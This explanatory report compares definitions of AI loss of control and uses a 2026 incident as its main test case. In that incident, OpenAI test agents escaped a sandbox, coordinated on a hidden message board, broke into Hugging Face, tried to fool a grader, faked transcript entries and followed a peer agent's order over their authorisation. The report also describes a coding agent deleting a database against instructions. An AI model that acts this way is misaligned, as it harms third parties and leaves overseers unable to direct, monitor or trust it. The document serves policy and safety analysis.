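# Defining loss of control over AI systems and model weights

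## Control, model weights and three test cases

"Loss of control" is an AI policy term for people no longer being able to govern an AI system that they built, own or depend on. Laws, company safety policies and research papers use the term in different senses. Some writers apply it only to a system that no longer obeys its developer. Others also count the theft of the file from which the system runs, or an employee's use of the system for purposes the company never approved.

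Sources can use "loss of control" differently even when they describe the same event. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the models as having escaped OpenAI's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the event as a "warning shot", a sign that loss-of-control incidents have become possible. Under that wording, the breach itself may not count as a loss-of-control incident.

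### Weights, copies and running systems

A modern AI model is a very long chain of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic, and training sets them. The developer shows the model examples or has it attempt tasks, measures how well it did, and shifts the numbers slightly so that it does better next time. After enough rounds, the developer has a file of billions or even trillions of numbers. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips along with a comparatively short program. In a process engineers call inference, the program turns a question into numbers, uses the weights to calculate the next fragment of an answer, then repeats the calculation with that fragment added.

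Anyone who has the file, the program and enough chips can therefore run the model without permission. They can also train it further, which usually costs a small fraction of the original training and can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. And they can copy the file exactly, like any other file, leaving the original in place and unchanged.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without a provider's approval. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how this helped its staff investigate an attack on the company. They first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then used their own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means that its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. No provider could block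 the requests, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. An attacker with the same weights could also have run the model without a provider blocking the requests.

An AI system is the model in operation, together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surroundings, and the same weights can behave very differently in different settings. After the breach, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise outside infrastructure during a hacking test. It found that placing the model inside the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. A single set of weights can also run as many separate instances. Each instance that can take actions through tools, such as typing commands or opening web pages, is an agent with its own task and history. Stopping an agent does not delete the weights file, and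 copies stored elsewhere remain if that file is deleted.

### What control consists of

Controlling an AI involves several abilities. It helps to distinguish them because each can fail while the others remain intact.

| Part of control | What it lets its holder do | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Have the system do the tasks it gets and keep within set limits | The system pursues something nobody asked for, in full view of staff who can end the run |
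| Modifying | Change the weights, instructions or tools so that later behaviour differs | Retraining no longer shifts a bad habit, though the system still halts on command |
| Stopping | End a run, or every run, and keep it ended | Nobody dares switch off an obedient system because a hospital now depends on it |
| Knowing | See what the system does in time to act | Nobody reads the logs of a system that, as it happens, is behaving well |
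| Excluding | Keep others from running, altering or copying the model | A thief has a copy, and the owner's copy obeys as before |

In practice, some of these losses occur together, often because of ignorance. A company that could end a run within a minute will not do so if it does not know that anything is wrong. Exclusion differs from the other losses, which a developer can often reverse on its own machines by retraining the model, rebuilding the sandbox or adding monitors. None of that work affects a copy on somebody else's computer.

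### Three questions for any definition

A definition of loss of control has to specify whether it concerns a model's behaviour or its weights. Control over behaviour depends on whether the running system acts within the limits people have set for it, while control over the weights depends on who holds the file and who can use it. Either kind of control can be lost without the other, since a model can misbehave badly without its file going anywhere, and a stolen model can still follow every instruction it gets.

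A definition also has to say whose control counts. The developer is the usual candidate, but a customer may be running the model, a government may claim authority over it, and bystanders may bear the harm. Hugging Face lost control over its own servers, but it never had any control over OpenAI's models. Whether a definition of losing control over AI should include that kind of loss is a matter of choice. Even "the developer" is ambiguous, because a company's researchers, security staff and executives may know different things at the same time.

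Cases also differ in whether the AI, an outsider or an insider takes control away. People can disagree about which it was even when they agree on the facts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the breach with the Morris worm, a student's program that got loose on the early internet in 1988, and asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the computer-crime law. In that comparison, the AI is the experiment and the people who ran it are responsible for it. Someone who thinks the models took control for themselves will describe the breach differently.

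### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which runs the leading public repository for sharing AI models and datasets, while they were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent receives a piece of software with a specified weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, the aim was to find the upper limit of the models' hacking ability in order to decide what safeguards they would need.

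Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" in its first disclosure, on July 21, but added a week later that it had never meant to release it. The research model made up about 95% of the attacking agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free computing credits. OpenAI could also redact non-public information.

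To measure the models at full strength, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. The evaluations also lacked those products' standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. The sandbox had one opening, an internal service from which agents could install software packages.

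Two months earlier, on May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, creating a message board between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the staff on call advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. On July 4, agent traffic overloaded the package service. The security team rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the board, and hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled this response did not see the significance of the message board. Whether OpenAI knew of the problem by then therefore depends on whose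 knowledge counts as the company's.

By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had a new board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. On July 10 one agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, which it had found exposed online. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and about 700 eventually took part. They went from running commands on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

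OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected keys to the company's cloud services, databases and staff messaging. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which Schneier quotes, reconstructs about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets and no other customer content. All five were apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. According to OpenAI, the agents also gained access to four accounts on other companies' services during the attack.

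Hugging Face and OpenAI at first took the motive to be theft of the test answers. METR found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent most of their effort from then on trying to fool that grader. They hoped Hugging Face might hold clues to how it worked. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak, and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. This suggests that theft was still part of the motive, though METR did not have time to check the labels closely. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

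Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their authorisation. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI describes another that paused over much the same point, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. This is a very clear failure of direction, since the agent understood its instructions but took a different order from a peer. Some agents refused to take part. METR's scan of the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

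Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its AI-assisted monitoring flagged, and by July 13 it had locked the agents out. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, when agents were attacking a different target, OpenAI's research infrastructure. There they gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets.

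The two investigations connected on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke Hugging Face credentials found among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. This is how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker. It went public on July 21. The first statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the August chronology shows that Hugging Face knew of the attack on its systems about a week before OpenAI did.

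Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could stop the agents, but doing so took several steps. Responders began ending the test runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. They then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used as message boards. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the research model's whole family and secured the weights. It later found one more version, which it shut down on July 29. Staff moved the files to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

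Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. They compare it with two earlier episodes. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude model in a spying campaign, but people directed the operation. A later Claude model broke out of a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it attacked nobody outside. In September 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked the breach as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models.

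Much remains unknown. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that any state law obliged OpenAI to report the breach, and listed what outsiders would need to learn about it. The August reports supplied much of this information. They did not include the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, although METR confirms that the prompt told agents to use only the intended weakness. METR's remit ended on July 13 and excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also could not establish why a large share of the agents stopped all at once early on July 12.

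The evidence may also be unreliable. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

The largest gap for a definition based on weights is that OpenAI's technical report does not state whether the agents ever reached any model's weights. They had administrator access inside OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it is reasonable to ask whether they did. The later lockdown of the files does not settle this, since a careful company would have locked them down in either case. On the published facts, the breach is a case about the agents' behaviour, and there is no evidence that any weights left OpenAI.

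### The copied-weights case and the insider case

The other two test cases are hypothetical, and their facts are fixed as follows.

In the copied-weights case, an outsider breaks into a frontier developer's storage and copies the complete weights of its most capable model. The thief also has the code and chips to run it. The developer's own copy still serves customers, follows instructions and stops when told to. For the first month, nobody at the company knows about the theft. The thief has not yet harmed anyone with the model. No AI helped with the break-in, and the model did nothing to bring it about.

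In the insider case, an employee of a frontier developer has a valid account on an internal model that lacks the safeguards of the company's public products. Over several evenings, the employee has the model search for weaknesses in a former employer's network. Company rules clearly forbid this, but the model does what the employee asks. The weights never leave the company's servers, and the access logs record an authorised person using an authorised tool. Nobody else at the company knows what the sessions are for.

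## When an AI system counts as out of control

Most published definitions of loss of control concern what an AI system does, regardless of where its weights are, but they vary widely. The broadest covers every case of a chatbot breaking a rule, while the narrowest covers nothing that has happened so far, including the breach at Hugging Face.

### Seven definitions

Many writers borrow their definition from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide range of tasks, "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and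 colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the 2025 wording left unclear whether a very difficult and expensive recovery still counted as loss of control, but under the 2026 wording it does.

The older phrase is still in use elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, applies the term to advanced AI systems that come to operate "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 wording was "advanced AI systems such as AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. The 2026 version drops the example, which makes the definition easier to apply to less capable systems.

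A third definition of this kind comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists. In a statement from the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which Stix and colleagues quote, the signatories described AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks".

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for the research organisation RAND, with a focus on the officials who would have to deal with an emergency. In their scenarios, the people overseeing an autonomous, general-purpose AI do not manage to hold it in check, and the results are unintended and "potentially catastrophic".

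The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* focuses on the operator instead. Under its definition, an AI system has moved so far outside its authorised limits that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". The paper's first sentence is much looser, and mentions only a system that "diverges from authorized constraints".

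The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, has the broadest definition. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which makes a loss-of-control scenario. The first six are acting against instructions or programming, deviating from rules, changing safety constraints without authorisation, going beyond the system's intended scope, pursuing goals its designers or operators did not intend, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The seventh covers any system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Most of these are forms of disobedience, and a system that breaks a rule meets the definition even if its operator is watching and can switch it off.

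| Source of the definition | Must recovery be out of reach? | Is harm required? | How capable must the system be? | What do people lose? | Whose loss counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, or extremely costly | No | General-purpose | Control | Everyone's |
| Singapore Consensus (Casper and Mindermann) | No clear path to it | No | "Advanced" | Control | Humans', without saying which |
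| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Not stated | Catastrophic and existential risk | General-purpose | Control | Everyone's |
| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | Not stated | Potentially catastrophic consequences | Autonomous and general-purpose | Oversight | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Risk of it | General-purpose, with systemic risk | Ability to direct, modify or shut down | Humans', without saying which |
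| Institute for Security and Technology | Operator cannot reverse the outcome | An undesired outcome | Any AI system | Ability to prevent, constrain or revert | The operator's |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Only in the seventh item | Any AI system | Usually just obedience | Designers' or operators' |

### Where the definitions differ

The two strictest conditions on recovery can give different results. The Singapore wording depends on whether there is a clear path back, and that depends on what people know at the time. Engineers might see no way to stop a system on Monday, because they do not understand how it keeps getting in, and find an easy one by Wednesday. Under the Singapore wording, control could arguably be lost on Monday and regained on Wednesday. The Safety Report's test depends on the cost of recovery, so the same episode would probably not count as a loss of control. Neither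 document sets a figure for the cost or specifies who has to bear it.

A definition that does not require harm can include some odd cases. Casper and Mindermann mention existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Suppose one of these copied itself across rented computers around the world and did nothing except pay its own bills. If tracking down every copy were extremely expensive, the agent would meet the Safety Report's definition while doing hardly any damage. It would not meet RAND's definition unless someone could explain how it might become catastrophic.

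The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is ambiguous about which items in its definition require harm. The words "harmful to humanity" come at the end of the list and most naturally apply only to the seventh item. But a lawyer could argue from the word "otherwise" that the first six items also have to be harmful to humanity, which would make the definition one of the narrowest instead of one of the broadest.

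None of the seven definitions requires superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, although Stix and colleagues found other writers who discuss loss of control in those terms. In the bill before the U.S. Congress, a loss-of-control scenario need only relate to "an artificial intelligence system", although the bill also has a category of "advanced" systems. These are systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The Safety Report argues that a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures before it could cause loss of control. This is a much more demanding standard than the report's definition suggests.

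Oversight and control can also fail separately. Oversight is mainly watching and checking, while control includes the power to change what happens. If nobody reads an agent's logs, oversight has failed even though the off switch still works. RAND's first condition is therefore easier to meet than the Safety Report's. The Singapore Consensus glossary includes both in its definition of control: "monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where needed".

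People can also give control away. Casper and Mindermann include "passively ceding control" in their definition, so it could cover the hospital that no longer dares to switch off an obedient system. The Safety Report distinguishes this passive loss from active loss, in which the AI undermines control, and covers only active loss in its chapter.

The last difference is whose loss of control counts. If hijackers take over an AI system and it does what they tell it, the system is not outside "anyone's" control, so the Safety Report and the Shanghai statement would exclude the case even if the owner had lost all control. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition refers only to the operator's control, so it could include the case if the system had also left its authorised limits.

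### The deleted database

Stix and colleagues apply two of these definitions to a real incident, in which an AI coding agent wiped a production database, the live data behind a working service, despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. They argue that the EU wording would cover the incident because the user could not reliably direct the system. The Safety Report's wording would not cover it, because the agent did not stay beyond human reach and regaining control was simple.

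The comparison was with the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, but the 2026 wording gives the same result. Replacing a lost database could be extremely costly, and might be impossible if nobody has kept a backup. But the Safety Report's definition concerns only the cost of regaining control of the AI system, not of repairing the damage, and in this case somebody could simply stop the agent.

The EU result is open to question. Losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model could mean losing any one of these abilities or all three. Stix and colleagues need the first reading, since the user could still shut the agent down. They also have to treat a single bad failure as evidence that direction was unreliable, which is reasonable for a tool that deletes databases but too strict for one that makes minor errors. The Code also lists loss of control as a systemic risk, a category it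 reserves for risks that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. One deleted database falls far short of that threshold, even though it fits the wording of the definition.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill easily covers the incident, because the agent acted contrary to its instructions. RAND's definition probably excludes it. Oversight did fail to constrain the agent, but losing one database is a catastrophe for its owner at most. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, the answer depends on whether the operator can revert the outcome. An operator with a recent backup has not lost control, but there is a fair case that an operator without one has, even though the agent behaved in exactly the same way.

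### The breach under the same definitions

The Hugging Face breach is a harder case because OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know it needed to. The bill clearly covers the breach, since the agents went beyond their assigned targets and some wrote that they were doing so. The EU wording also covers it if read the same way as in the database case, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its models, even though it could still modify them and shut them down.

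RAND's definition fits well in one respect, because human oversight clearly failed. Whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic" depends on which hypothetical harms one counts. The agents took little customer data, but attackers with the same access could have done far more damage.

Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, whether the agents were out of control depends on the meaning of "able". OpenAI was able to constrain them throughout in the sense that its staff could have ended the test runs on any day. But staff could not act on an attack they did not know about, so in another sense OpenAI was unable to constrain them. The definition does not specify which sense applies.

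The Safety Report's definition excludes the breach, because OpenAI's shutdown took about ten days and nothing published suggests that the cost was extreme. The Shanghai statement excludes it too, because people were able to stop the agents. The Singapore wording is slightly less clear. For a few days in July, nobody had a clear path to stopping the attack at its source, because the people who knew about it could not identify the model and the people who could shut down the model were unaware of the attack. But once the two companies had connected their investigations, the path was short, so the breach most likely falls outside this definition as well.

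Forlini could therefore say the models had escaped OpenAI's control, while OpenAI could call the same event a warning shot. Each description fits a published definition.

The breach weakens the Safety Report's account of how far away loss of control is. In February 2026, the report judged that agents could not operate autonomously for sustained periods, and that models showing the relevant behaviours typically failed in basic ways or were detected. Five months later, agents sustained an attack for days before their developer noticed. The report names three factors that would allow loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. All three were present to some degree in July, but the breach fell outside the definition because people could still switch the agents off.

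The Institute for Security and Technology also offers a scale of warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of control that corrective measures cannot fix. The breach is hard to place on this scale. Level 1 is for behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations. The agents were taking a test, but they attacked another company's live servers. The signs of level 4 include measurable harm, evidence of strategic concealment, and at least three of the institute's seven indicators in a single case. The breach arguably had all of these. The agents acquired resources without authorisation, faked entries in their transcripts, and coordinated in ways that got round human control, which the institute counts as a form of manipulation. But level 4 also includes widespread incidents in production, and this was one incident. It is unclear from the scale whether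 a case needs every sign.

### What it means to be in control

Several of these difficulties arise because the definitions explain loss without explaining control. Other safety-critical industries are not much help, because they use the term in different ways. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity, and either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source in the nuclear sector.

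In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) count someone as being in control if they can choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" and then reach them reliably. They argue that definitions from engineering are too narrow, because a government or a schoolteacher can be in control without an engineer's physical levers. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states, and it cannot be something that is certain to happen anyway. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow therefore does not control the sunrise. A lottery winner does not control the lottery either, because nobody can win it reliably without cheating.

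This definition moves attention from the AI to the people around it. Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal, which could be a person, a company or a whole research community, from the system it uses to reach the goal. They then set out four conditions for being in control:

- The entity can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
- Its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
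- The system has "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with one another and with the overall goal.

Control can fail at any of these, and people can lose it without an AI taking it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people have generated with AI. The judges can no longer check everything in front of them, so they lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI is running the court.

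On this account, control is always relative to a particular person or organization and to a particular level. In the breach, Hugging Face for a while could not achieve its goal of keeping intruders off its servers. OpenAI lost control at a low level, because it could not run a test as designed, but it kept control of its business as a whole. A phrase like "outside human control" obscures the difference between these losses.

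Some social theorists reject the idea of control altogether. Watson and Brezovec, as discussed by Chin and colleagues, argue that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, not command it, and that control over politics or public debate is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as shaping the conditions in which a system operates, are also forms of control, because they are ways of reliably getting what one wants.

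A more practical objection is that the definition covers too much. Chin and colleagues' examples of goal misalignment include an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. They accept that loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time, and they leave the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" to be decided in each context. The definition is reasonable for studying how control fails, but it would give very little help to an official deciding whether to declare an emergency.

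### Control as a loop of commands and feedback

Safety engineering has a more concrete model, Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands through an actuator to some process, and sensors send back measurements of the process. The controller uses these measurements to update its model of the process and choose the next command. Accidents happen when this loop no longer keeps the process within its safety constraints.

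Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this model to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In the simplest version, the controller is a human team, the controlled process contains the AI, and one of the commands is a kill switch. The model's method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the control loops, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each unsafe command could come about.

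A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller can fail to give it when it is necessary, give it when it is not, give it at the wrong time, or keep it going for the wrong length of time. At least three of these appear in the history of the breach. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a run using the agents' message board, but nobody gave the command to stop it. The interruption in early July was too short, and agents were back on the internet a day after hacking evaluations resumed. The shutdown that began on July 19 worked, but came more than a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

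Other parts of the loop had failed too. OpenAI had sensors, which were monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it did not use them on these evaluations. Its leaders also misunderstood the process, because they did not see what the message board meant. The actuator probably worked best, since the runs ended when OpenAI finally told them to. This description is more useful than "the models escaped" because it helps identify a repair for each part that failed.

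Barrett and colleagues stress that control can fail even when every component works as intended. The combination of an AI that follows its training exactly and supervisors who follow their procedures can still be dangerous. One reason is that people may not be able to respond as fast as the AI acts. An investigation that looks only for a broken component would miss this kind of failure.

The method cannot guarantee that analysts will find every hazard, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it would work for a superintelligence. They suggest that if no effective control loop is possible for some future system, designers could at least learn from the analysis that they should not build it. Their detailed work covers only a very simple loop and excludes interactions between AI agents, which were central to the Hugging Face breach.

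*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to study coding agents that work inside an AI company. Under its definition, people lose control when they can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes AI makes to internal code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment within the time needed to prevent serious harm. None of the seven definitions above includes such a deadline.

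The deadline largely settles whether OpenAI was "able" to stop its agents, because an ability to stop them on July 19 did not help Hugging Face on July 11. Under this definition, an operator that would always find out too late has lost control, even if it has a working off switch. However, someone has to decide how much time is available and which harms are serious, and two reasonable analysts could disagree.

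Carlucci and colleagues tested their approach on an imaginary company they assembled from developers' published safety policies, other public materials and existing laws. They found that the public documents describe monitoring and access controls fairly thoroughly but are much vaguer about who is responsible for what. For example, the documents name somebody who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can restrict it. A real company may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot check, and staff may fail to order a stop if nobody is clearly responsible for doing so.

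### Narrow or broad

Stix and colleagues warn that calling every malfunction a loss of control would be "crying wolf" and may lead the public to see the whole risk as speculative. They add that without an agreed definition, people may fail to recognise early warning signs.

The case for a narrow definition is strongest in emergency planning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's 2026 wording because it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different kind of urgency. Emergency measures are disruptive, and officials who have responded to repeated false alarms will be slower to respond to a real emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A narrow definition offers a starting point for setting them.

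The Safety Report's definition is not quite as narrow as that argument needs, however. It does not mention catastrophe, and the self-funding agent that only pays its own bills would still qualify. Timing is a bigger problem. Responders often cannot know whether recovery is impossible or merely very expensive until they have tried it, so they would not know whether the definition applied in the first hours of an incident, when a response would do the most good. They could sensibly act when loss of control looks likely, without waiting for confirmation, but then they would be responding to a set of warning signs, and the definition of the final state would have little effect on when they act.

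Supporters of a broad definition base their argument on those warning signs. Small failures can come from the same weaknesses as large ones, and they are much easier to study because people survive them. Chin and colleagues add that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose control of things they care about. A definition that covers only the final catastrophe would exclude all of these cases.

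It is hard to decide how minor an incident can be and still count as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, observes that a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails is "technically a loss of control event". There could be an enormous number of these in a day. A count that included both these and the Hugging Face breach would be almost useless to a regulator, and anyone who wanted to dismiss the risk could point out that most of the cases were trivial.

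Stix and colleagues propose defining loss of control broadly and sorting events by degree. Casper and Mindermann instead keep the term narrow and use a separate one, "control-undermining" behaviour, for what they consider early warning signs that researchers can already measure. This second approach avoids false alarms without ignoring the evidence, as long as somebody also acts on the warning signs.

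The alert of June 27 shows why that condition matters. Under the Safety Report's definition, the staff who advised against stopping the run were right that it was not a loss of control, because anyone could have ended it in minutes. But the agents' use of a message board that was never meant to exist would have been a clear example of control-undermining behaviour. A rule to halt any run showing such behaviour until someone had explained it would have applied two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

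## Degrees of loss of control

With a yes-or-no definition, a deleted database and a global disaster either get the same label or one of them gets no label at all. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, published in November 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees instead:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually manage it, perhaps at great cost.
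- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be and is permanent. The main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not consider deviation to be loss of control, even though it is one of their three degrees. Their proposal therefore still has a yes-or-no line between deviation and bounded loss of control, and where that line falls matters a lot.

### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

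The degrees come from published stories and arguments about how AI could go wrong. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments for scenarios, meaning passages that explain in some detail how an outcome comes about. Most of the works never use the phrase "loss of control", so the researchers kept the scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of it, from the EU Code of Practice, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, 12 of which had an outcome specific enough to estimate its economic cost.

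The scenarios differed mainly in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to stop whatever it has already set in motion. Stix and colleagues compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes partway through, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up.

Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic cost to measure both how many people a scenario would hurt and how long the harm would last. They reasoned that a disaster usually costs more if it hurts more people, and that blackouts, heatwaves and recessions usually cost more the longer they last. For about half of the scenarios they found an existing estimate for a similar event, and for the rest they made rough calculations. In one scenario, AI systems that manage the electricity grid cause long blackouts.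 They assumed that 5–15% of demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, and valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. The midpoint of the results is $2.26 trillion.

### Turning dollars into a score

The costs vary so much that Stix and colleagues put them on a logarithmic scale, using this formula:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

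On a logarithmic scale, a cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, so each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62.

The $1.4 billion comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the U.S. Department of Homeland Security identified the greatest threats to the country in 2011. The department counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, a figure that Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, however, the department's threshold was $100 million. With the same adjustment, that would have put the line at about 55. Stix and colleagues chose the highest threshold available, although an AI that damaged a power station would be more like the events with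 the lower threshold.

The upper limit represents an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no accepted dollar figure for this and describe their boundary as illustrative. They price extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth ($487 trillion) and a 2004 estimate of $600 trillion by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a human life at $50,000.

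The table gives their prices, with scores worked out from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI makes illicit copies of itself and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant gradually makes its users more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Three months of blackouts in the EU and the United States | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed forces start a conflict in Southeast Asia | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
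| A security AI locks people out of hospital and port systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| AI-assisted bioweapons cause a pandemic like COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Shutting down an automated economy causes a depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An engineered virus kills 25–35% of people | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

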